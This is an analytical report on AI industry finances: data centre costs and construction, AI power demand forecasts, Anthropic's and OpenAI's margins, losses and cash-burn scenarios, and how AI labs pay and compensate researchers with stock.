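Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to explain why companies keep building data centres. In the third quarter AWS grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years, while Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google Cloud more than doubled. Amazon expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's order book rose 73% in a year to $677 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. CoreWeave's order book grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months.

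Profits are rising too, but they are still small next to the spending. Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment over the past twelve months, judging by its operating and free cash flow, and most of that was for AWS. AWS's quarterly operating profit rose by $6.4 billion over the same period, or about $26 billion a year. The comparison is harsh on Amazon because many of the new sites and chips haven't started earning money. But much of the return depends on future profits, and chips don't have long to earn back their cost. Alphabet says servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, generally last six years.

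The order books are weaker evidence than they look because the same few customers appear in several of them. OpenAI's $250 billion contract could account for up to 37% of Microsoft's order book. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave would all have to cut their order books at once.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Chips and other computing equipment make up $30 billion of that. The other $14 billion pays for land, the building, construction workers, and electrical and cooling equipment. Other estimates range from the research firm Bernstein's $35 billion to Nvidia's 2025 figure of $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

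The estimates differ partly because they assume different chips. Bernstein priced Nvidia's GB200 systems at about $5.9 million a rack and suggested that Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive generations. The estimates also depend on whether the gigawatt refers to the servers or the whole site. In another model, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power the servers use. On that assumption, $44 billion per gigawatt of servers is about $39 billion per gigawatt of site power.

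That other model estimates the yearly cost of owning and running a site with one gigawatt of servers, including a return on the money invested. Epoch AI puts it at about $8.5 billion if the builder replaces the equipment on a typical schedule. The cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven, so their lifespan matters a great deal to anyone who lends against them. Electricity matters much less, at about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, at the prices and usage in the model.

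### How long it takes to build

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of the largest one has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. SpaceX has been the fastest builder. It aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also counted five gigawatt-scale sites due to open in 2026. The first phase of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will probably not open until January 2028.

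At an investment conference in November, the investor Ron Baron said SpaceX builds a data centre in eight or nine months for $35 billion, while competitors need two and a half years and $60 billion (Asianet Newsable, *SpaceX Wants To Turn AI Compute Into A $500B Business Next Year*, 2026). This probably exaggerates SpaceX's lead, since Epoch AI's satellite and permit data show that rivals' largest sites open within two years, and the $60 billion figure is at the top of the range of estimates per gigawatt.

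### Microsoft's late deliveries

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capex in the third quarter, less than the $50 billion it had forecast. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reported that Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reported that the delayed capacity was under "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, in which Microsoft rents chips from another company. Microsoft now expects the capacity in the first half of 2027.

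Lower capex helped Microsoft's cash flow, but the finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, so the delay probably lost Azure some sales. Delays are a bigger problem for the suppliers. Under a contract like Nscale's with Anthropic, a neocloud can't bill for late capacity but still owes interest on its loans. Microsoft didn't name the late suppliers, but shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, which both supply it, fell about 5% after the announcement.

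Mint suggests that the delays may reflect wider problems with electricity and local opposition. Memory is also scarce. The investment bank Jefferies said in May that only three companies supply most of the memory AI needs, which gives them unusual power to raise prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Hood gave higher memory and storage costs as one reason Microsoft's spending will accelerate in early 2027. Part of the growth in capex therefore comes from higher prices rather than more computing.

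Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in October that electricity generation, cooling and related equipment were limiting the company more than the supply of chips (BNT, *Спейсекс" може да задмине "Гугъл" по мощности за AI за 18 месеца*, 2026). AI companies have struggled to get connections to the electricity grid, so many install gas turbines on site. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre this way in 122 days (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026). Because electricity is a small share of the total cost, a builder can afford to pay much more for power that arrives sooner. But turbines cause local air pollution, and SpaceX has to retire its last temporary ones in Southaven, Mississippi, by July 2027.

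It's less clear whether money or construction is the tighter limit. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. The Information, however, described capital as the main bottleneck. Both can be right about different companies. Microsoft had money to spend but couldn't get the capacity, while CoreWeave says nearly all of its power is online or has permits, and it is avoiding expensive debt. Epoch AI's study also came before the autumn, when the cost of insuring many AI companies' debt against default rose.

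### How much power AI could use by 2030

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Ostrovsky finds that if power needs keep doubling roughly every year, as they have recently, AI data centres in the US alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier forecast by Epoch AI and the energy research institute EPRI, reported by Modern Power Systems, was just over 50 gigawatts. For comparison, all of American industry used about 120 gigawatts on average in 2025.

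The International Energy Agency is more cautious. In November 2026 it projected that data centres worldwide would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase. That is an average of about 43 gigawatts of extra AI demand. If AI sites run at 71% of capacity, as Epoch AI assumes, they would need about 60 gigawatts of new capacity. Adding the 30 gigawatts for existing chips gives about 90 gigawatts worldwide, less than the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI's trend gives for the US alone. The agency's projection accounts for slow grid connections and shortages of memory and power equipment, whereas Epoch AI's figure assumes that the trend continues.

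Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably find enough power. If data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25%, the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, though partly shutting down AI systems is technically difficult.

Money could also be a limit. The forecasts Vanguard collected total about $4.6 trillion of hyperscaler capex from 2027 to 2030. At $44 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 105 gigawatts worldwide if none of it were spent on warehouses, replacement chips or ordinary cloud services. Much of it will be spent on those, so reaching 100 gigawatts in the US alone would take cheaper data centres or a lot more money from neoclouds, SpaceX and their lenders.

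## Can the labs earn enough to pay for the computing?

Builders and lenders will get their money back only if the labs can keep paying rent. A lab can make a good profit on every customer and still lose money as a company, because it also has to pay for developing its next model. Anthropic's accounts separate the profit on customers from the cost of developing models, but the public figures for OpenAI mostly don't.

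### What Anthropic earns from its customers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after covering the computing used to serve paying customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Anthropic reported most of the amounts below, and Tom's Hardware estimated the amounts for free users and research.

| | January to June 2026 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $1.16 billion |
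| Compute for paying customers | $2.38 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Compute for free users, at most | $0.64 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | $1.20 billion |
| All compute | $8.95 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving paying customers | 85% | 12% |

Partner fees and marketing reduce the 85 cents to 66, which is still well above the 40% to 50% that PitchBook thought Anthropic needed to justify its May valuation.

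Anthropic would probably earn less per customer if it had plenty of computing. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning customers wanted more than it could supply. A company in that position can keep its serving chips busy almost all the time and has little reason to offer discounts.

Suppose a lab has chips that cost $15 a month and bring in $100 a month when fully used. If new capacity left the chips only 60% busy and competition cut prices by 20%, they would bring in $48 and still cost $15. The margin would still be 69%, down from 85%, but the money left for research, staff and everything else would fall from $85 to $33.

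The margin also depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and research. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, but the split matters less than the shortage. If a tenth of the $5.9 billion had actually supported customers, the margin would have been 82%.

### Can a lab cut its research?

Research compute is the largest cost that a lab can choose to cut without immediately losing sales. If Anthropic had used half as much in the first half of the year, and had not had to pay for the rest, its $693 million operating loss would have been a profit of about $2.3 billion.

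Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted chips whether or not it runs experiments on them. Cutting research saves money only if Anthropic can sell the spare capacity to customers, rent it out or use it to replace more expensive short-notice capacity.

Anthropic also depends on new models for its sales. According to El Comercio's *La triple amenaza que enfrenta Anthropic con su debut en Wall Street*, more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped training, its profits would probably be high for a few months, until customers moved to other companies' newer models. Much of its research spending is therefore closer to a running cost than to an optional investment. Even continued spending may not be enough, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any training run could fail, as Financial Express reported.

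### From profit to loss in three months

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The increase breaks down roughly as follows:

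- Compute cost $9.9 billion, about $4.3 billion more than in the second quarter.
- A programme that matches employees' charitable donations led to a $2 billion charge, which used no cash.
- Everything else added about $0.6 billion.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) put the quarter's profit at more than $1 billion in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. The reported result was well below that, mostly because of the charge, which had little to do with selling Claude.

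Computing still took a larger share of Anthropic's revenue, rising from 48% in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Observer. The company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic mainly blamed the $5.0 billion of compute it had rented at short notice. If that capacity cost one and a half times the long-term price, a long-term contract would have saved about $1.7 billion and raised the adjusted margin to about 25%. The problem should shrink as contracted capacity opens, though Anthropic could then have more than it needs.

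Anthropic also had operating cash flow of $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. This measure doesn't subtract capital expenditure, but it is a better guide than the accounting loss to whether Anthropic can pay this year's bills.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to investor documents described by Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. On an adjusted basis, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with Anthropic's 85 cents. The companies may adjust their results differently, and Anthropic's figures come from a stock-exchange filing, but these differences are too small to explain much of the gap.

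OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the quarter, including stock pay. The Financial Times reported that this was more than Anthropic has lost from operations in its whole history, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's adjusted loss was 150% of revenue in the second quarter and 109% in the third, so its margin is improving. Its total loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic, so higher sales will take longer to reduce the loss.

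OpenAI is burning cash faster than it expected. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. It burned $8 billion in 2025 and had first expected to burn $25 billion this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). OpenAI has also raised its revenue forecast by 16%, to $35 billion. If revenue is about $5 billion higher and cash burn is $20 billion higher, spending must be about $25 billion above the original plan.

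### If OpenAI's revenue falls short

OpenAI's five-year plan projects a cash burn of $278 billion, and even that depends on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Compute alone would cost more over those five years than the company expects to earn.

OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. If revenue fell 20% short over the whole period and spending didn't change, the cash burn would rise by 60%, to $446 billion.

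A delay would do more damage, because OpenAI expects to earn 42% of its five-year revenue in 2030 alone. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and then followed the original plan one year late, the five-year total would fall to $540 billion and the cash burn would reach $578 billion, more than double the plan.

OpenAI could cut some of its spending, but probably not the roughly $620 billion due on its signed cloud contracts by the end of 2030. In the table, OpenAI cancels half or all of the other $236 billion of planned compute:

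| Case, 2026 to 2030 | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | $840 billion | $856 billion | $262 billion | $278 billion |
| Revenue 20% lower, no cuts | $672 billion | $856 billion | $262 billion | $446 billion |
| Revenue 20% lower, half of the uncovered compute cancelled | $672 billion | $738 billion | $262 billion | $328 billion |
| Revenue 20% lower, all of it cancelled | $672 billion | $620 billion | $262 billion | $210 billion |
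| One-year delay, no cuts | $540 billion | $856 billion | $262 billion | $578 billion |
| One-year delay, all of the uncovered compute cancelled | $540 billion | $620 billion | $262 billion | $342 billion |

The cases with cuts leave out two effects that work in opposite directions. Less computing would probably mean weaker models and fewer customers, which would increase the burn, but some other costs, such as fees to partners, would fall with revenue. If all costs other than computing also fell by 20%, the burn in each of the three cases with 20% lower revenue would be about $52 billion smaller.

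OpenAI said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it burns $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year and still meets its five-year total for cash burn, it will burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. Even if the plan works, it needs to raise about $100 billion more by 2030. If revenue were 20% lower and it didn't cut spending, it would need about $270 billion. According to CNA (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was on track to use up the $122 billion it raised in March by 2028.

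### Can Anthropic pay its bills?

Anthropic can easily pay the $70.7 billion it owes on its contracts in the year to September 2027, even if its revenue doesn't grow. The contracts alone would take all of that revenue, which was about $68 billion at an annual pace in the third quarter. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private share sale added about $118 billion.

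Anthropic's compute bills after that are much larger, averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and made an adjusted profit of 15%, so its other costs, excluding stock pay and donations, were about 27%. If those other costs stay at 27% of revenue, Anthropic needs revenue of about $160 billion a year to cover its compute contracts, roughly twice its run-rate in October.

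If revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace instead, Anthropic would be about $21 billion short in the first year and $66 billion short in each year after that. The shortfall would total about $237 billion by the end of 2030, slightly less than the $250 billion it now has. Anthropic would therefore have just enough money for four years without growth, but only if it bought no computing beyond its contracts. It would need new money to pay for much of the extra TPU capacity it expects to use from 2028.

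Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. Its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra, about a fifth of what Anthropic owes on its contracts over the following year. About 79% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use. They can cut their spending in a week, while some of Anthropic's contracts with suppliers run for ten years or more.

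Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that misjudging the pace or timing of demand by about a year could bankrupt an AI company, according to Soha's *Anthropic hướng tới IPO kỷ lục* (2026). The calculations above suggest that Anthropic now has more room for error than that because it has raised so much money. OpenAI is closer to the situation he described.

### Are the labs in a bubble?

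People who call AI a bubble usually mean that investors are paying for more computing than customers will ever pay to use. Anthropic's accounts show that its paying customers, as a group, bring in more than it costs to serve them, contrary to some critics' claim that labs lose money on every answer they sell. The serious disagreement is about whether revenue can keep growing at good margins as the new data centres open.

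Optimists expect customers to buy more as AI gets cheaper. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient, and that it kept its margins while cutting prices. If the price of a task falls by 40%, customers have to buy 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. So far they have bought far more than that, and Anthropic's revenue has kept rising. Its continuing business customers together spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. Around 250 customers each spent at least $10 million over the past twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

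Better chips could help too. 22V Research (2026) argues that Anthropic can get more computing from the same sites as it installs newer chips, while the cost of the buildings and power stays fairly stable. The extra output could more than make up for falling prices. But chips and other equipment make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost, and Anthropic has to pay for each new generation, which weakens the argument.

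The losses are also small compared with revenue. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that about 4% more revenue, or 7% less spending on compute, would have erased Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. He added that the harder problem is keeping margins steady while capacity grows.

Pessimists doubt that Anthropic can earn enough to pay for its computing. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners thinks it could be profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses, according to Hindustan Times. New Constructs, an investment research firm, called Anthropic's listing an unprecedented test of investors' credulity. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had already slowed sharply by then.

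Falling prices are their main evidence. Morningstar, another research firm, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97%, from $17 to 50 cents, between late 2024 and autumn 2026, El Comercio reported. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80% in July. But these figures overstate the pressure on the labs, because many customers move to better, more expensive models as the old ones get cheaper. Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 while prices were falling. The risk is that customers stop finding the newest model worth the extra money.

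That seems to have happened to OpenAI this autumn. GPT-6 brought a surge in sales in September, but growth then stalled, partly because GPT-6.2 had a cooler reception. OpenAI had planned for growth to continue for years.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cheapest models sell for less than they cost to run, with lenders covering the difference. If those lenders stopped lending, prices might rise and help Anthropic, but a credit squeeze could also make its own data centres harder to finance.

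Some current spending may also be wasteful. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, and it would lose that revenue by enforcing those rules.

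Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Its amended filing gave no further detail on how much of its revenue depends on the practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

The effects of a fall in the labs' revenue could spread quickly. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple blow" from AI companies' investments in one another, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. After the reports of OpenAI's weak sales, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% on 4 December and Japan's fell 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, though investors had other worries too. OpenAI hadn't missed a payment, but investors feared it might buy less later.

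There is stronger evidence that demand is real than that it can support the prices and spending plans based on it. Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to serve them, and many keep increasing their spending. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both planned for revenue several times today's, and OpenAI's experience shows that growth can stop suddenly.

### What can a lab do if revenue falls short?

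The easiest cost to cut is compute rented at short notice, because a fall in demand would reduce the need for it. Anthropic could also use its right to leave the SpaceX contract. Limiting free use would save much less, since free access to Claude cost at most $640 million in the first half of the year.

A lab can also look for new customers. OpenAI's advertising business has reached $3 billion in annualised revenue less than a year after it began, according to Hindustan Times, and the company is preparing models for cybersecurity. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, so advertising could grow a lot. It now brings in about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, far too little to fill a 20% gap.

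Selling more shares would bring in much larger sums. If OpenAI raised the missing $100 billion at its current $1.25 trillion valuation, the new investors would get about 8% of the company, or 16% at half that valuation. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but they would lose much more if OpenAI ran out of money. A $270 billion gap would be harder to fill, because new investors would get 43% of the company at half the current valuation.

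OpenAI may also struggle to find buyers for its shares. By early December it had raised only about $15 billion of its $20 billion autumn round. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI improved soon, according to Dina. It could borrow instead, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its debt expensive. Suppliers that depend on OpenAI might let it pay later, but they would then need money to pay their own lenders.

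If none of this is enough, a lab has to cut research. It could use its research chips to serve paying customers, if it still had customers waiting, or rent them to other companies. Either would bring in money quickly but leave less computing for the next model, and Anthropic's sales show how much a lab depends on new models.

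## What do the labs pay their researchers?

The labs spend much less on staff than on compute, but the cost per person is very high. Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its compute bill, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is an annual rate of nearly $1.3 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Roughly $830,000 of that was stock, and about $460,000 covered salaries, benefits and other costs. The average includes office staff as well as leading researchers, so it isn't a typical salary for either.

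### How a package is built

Most packages combine a salary, stock and sometimes a signing bonus. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who manages the risks of its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining, which the employer can often reclaim if the person leaves early. Some Chinese AI companies offer recruits three months' pay if they join within a week, two months' pay within two weeks and nothing after three weeks, according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

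Stock usually comes as options or restricted stock units (RSUs). Before tax, an option to buy a share at $1.30 brings in $81.70 when the share price is $83, while an RSU brings in the full $83. Staff earn either kind over time, a process called vesting. In 2024 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options at $1.30. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three.

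Most of Anthropic's RSUs also vest over four years, but until November they had a second condition, that the company list its shares. Staff could therefore work for years without owning any of the shares, and would have received none if the company had never listed.

Staff of a private company may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it, which is one reason labs organise tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI held at least eight share sales in five years and paid its employees more than $9 billion. In Anthropic's first buyback, in May 2025, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

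In April 2026 Anthropic's staff and other shareholders sold 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later, those shares were worth $14.9 billion at the listing price, more than three times the sale price.

### What a $100 million package pays

Suppose a lab offers a researcher $100 million over four years. The package consists of $500,000 a year in salary, a $10 million signing bonus and $88 million of RSUs that vest evenly.

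- In the first year, the researcher earns $32.5 million.
- If the researcher leaves after 18 months and keeps the bonus, the total is about $44 million.
- If the share price halves just after the grant, the four years pay $56 million. The result is the same if half the RSUs depend on a target that the researcher misses.
- If the share price doubles instead, the four years pay $188 million.

A press report could fairly call any of these a $100 million offer.

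Anthropic's filing gives individual pay only for its top executives, and the value of their stock depends heavily on the valuation date. The company put chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at $17.96 million, including $654,167 in salary and $13.3 million in RSUs and options, according to Financial Express. At the listing price, the same RSUs and options were worth about $222 million, although the RSUs vest in stages until late 2028. Rao's recorded pay for 2025 was $720,250 because he received no new stock that year, but his options from 2024 were worth about $1.1 billion at the listing price.

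### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Meta was recruiting for a new unit to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. According to The Verge, he said that only a few people in leadership roles had offers of that size, and that the sums combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, also denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Altman had an interest in making Meta's recruits look mercenary, and Meta in discouraging its existing staff from asking for the same pay. Later reports describe packages spread over several years, which fits Bosworth's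 account better.

The New York Times reported that Meta had doubled its offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, to about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate and ridiculous.

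More than 20 OpenAI employees moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in three steps:

1. It signalled that it would raise pay for some employees, according to Muppidi, in *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*.
2. In August 2025 it gave some researchers and engineers a one-off bonus, worth millions of dollars in some cases.
3. It later ended a rule that new staff had to work for six months before any of their stock vested.

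Jacobs points out in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that most Silicon Valley companies use a waiting period like this to limit staff turnover. Without it, a recruit who leaves after three months keeps some stock, so joining OpenAI is less risky.

### Stock pay across OpenAI

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The figure comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors, which the Wall Street Journal saw. It implies a total of about $6 billion, or 46% of the year's revenue.

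The Journal found that OpenAI's average stock pay per employee was 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public, which would put theirs at about $44,000. Jacobs reports that OpenAI's average was seven times Google's 2003 level after adjusting for inflation, but NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* puts the adjusted figure at about 4.5 times and treats the 34-times figure as unadjusted.

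Altman himself owned no shares and had a salary of $76,000, Fortune (2026) reported.

The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are better evidence than a leaked average, though they cover only 110 people. Staff costs were £258 million in 2025, or about £2.3 million per person, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Share awards made up £168 million of that, or about £1.5 million per person. Wages averaged £794,000, some of which may have been one-off payments like those of August 2025, since companies usually count cash bonuses as wages.

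Stock pay was a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at most technology companies before they listed:

| Company and period | Stock pay as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 46% |
| Palantir, 2020 | 33% |
| Anthropic, 2025, without RSUs | 26% |
| Google, before its listing | 15% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, without RSUs | 14% |
| Facebook, before its listing | 6% |

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI expected its stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030. That would bring it to about $21 billion in 2030, or 6% of the $350 billion of revenue the company now plans for that year. If revenue falls well short of the plan, stock pay will remain well above 6% of revenue.

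### Stock pay across Anthropic

Anthropic's stock compensation expense was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit. The figure comes from a stock-exchange filing, so it is more reliable than OpenAI's, but it excludes restricted stock units (RSUs). The RSUs were conditional on Anthropic going public. Anthropic could not count on that until it happened, so it recorded no expense for them.

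If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded an immediate expense of $2.9 billion for RSUs that staff had already worked for. It would have recorded another $23.7 billion over an average of about 2.1 years. That is very roughly $11 billion a year, or $2 million for each of the 5,300 staff, which is more than OpenAI's 2025 average. After 30 June, Anthropic granted another 91 million RSUs, worth $5.8 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

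The expense also says little about what staff end up with, because Anthropic fixes the cost of each award largely when it grants it. Someone who received shares at an early price can therefore have a fortune that barely appears in the accounts. The table shows what $1 million of stock would have been worth at the listing price if Anthropic had granted it at the price of each date:

| Date | Share price | Value at $83 |
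|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $14.8 million |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $5.9 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.2 million |
| After June 2026 | about $64 | $1.3 million |

The first three prices are what investors paid. Staff often got a lower price, because the company valued ordinary shares below the ones investors bought. In June 2025 it granted options with an exercise price of $2.38 a share.

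### Does each employee have $44 million?

At the end of September, staff and other holders had 1.77 billion options, and Anthropic had promised another 1.03 billion shares as RSUs. At the $83 listing price, these 2.8 billion shares would be worth $232.5 billion, according to NDTV Profit. Dividing that by 5,300 employees gives nearly $44 million each.

Much of that wealth is not yet available to staff:

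1. **Exercise price.** Option holders have to pay an average of $2.91 a share, or about $5 billion in total. That leaves $227 billion.
2. **Unvested RSUs.** Holders had not yet met the service condition for the 1.03 billion RSUs when the company listed. Taking them out leaves about $142 billion.
3. **Unvested options.** Anthropic reported $119 billion of paper gains on options at the end of September, and about $73 billion of that had vested, according to The Standard. If the same proportion applies at $83, about $87 billion is left.
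4. **Tax.** Top earners in California can pay about half of such income in tax, which would leave roughly $43 billion.

The $43 billion comes to about $8 million each for 5,300 people. That is too high as an average for current staff, because former employees hold some of the options. But the calculation leaves out shares that people got by exercising options earlier, and more options vest every month.

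Shareholdings are also very uneven. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four fifths of its current staff joined later, mostly at higher share prices. Options it had granted by the end of 2023 cost an average of 52 cents. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million of vested stock before tax. Both estimates come from models, because the filing doesn't show individual holdings.

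Some of the employees who benefit have ordinary jobs. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative role, managing calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus stock. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, expects early junior staff to do better than senior people who joined just before the listing.

### When staff can sell

Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on 19 November, the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Someone with 100,000 vested shares could have sold 10,000 on the first day, for about $970,000 at the closing price, and could sell 35,000 more after the results. The seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

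After those two openings, most staff will have to use a trading plan, which sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending that to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Other large technology companies usually require these plans only for senior managers. Anthropic's rule makes insider trading less likely, but it stops staff from selling quickly if the share price starts to fall.

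Staff may also be selling at the same time as many other shareholders. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reported that, according to the preliminary prospectus, up to 1.7 billion shares could become free to sell just after the 2026 results. The listing put only about 1.1 billion on the market. If many holders sell at once, the price could drop before staff with trading plans reach their sale dates.

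### Pay at Meta, Google and younger labs

Meta and Google pay in publicly traded shares, so their staff can sell vested stock without a tender offer. Neither company publishes individual researchers' pay, but both report the pay of their median employee. In 2024 it was about $417,000 at Meta and $332,000 at Alphabet, including stock. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year, about 150 times Meta's median.

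Even that median is high by the standards of ordinary engineers. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in wages in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Younger labs can pay large salaries too. Business Insider reported in 2025, citing US visa filings, that Thinking Machines was paying technical staff $450,000 to $500,000 a year. Shares in younger labs are riskier, because staff can't sell them unless the company arranges a share sale, goes public or is acquired.

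### Pay in China

Chinese companies pay their best researchers less than the largest reported American offers, but pay has risen quickly at every level. Wallstreetcn collected these yearly packages from headhunters and company staff, so they are rough:

| Group | Yearly package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model researchers | more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) | A few at each company |
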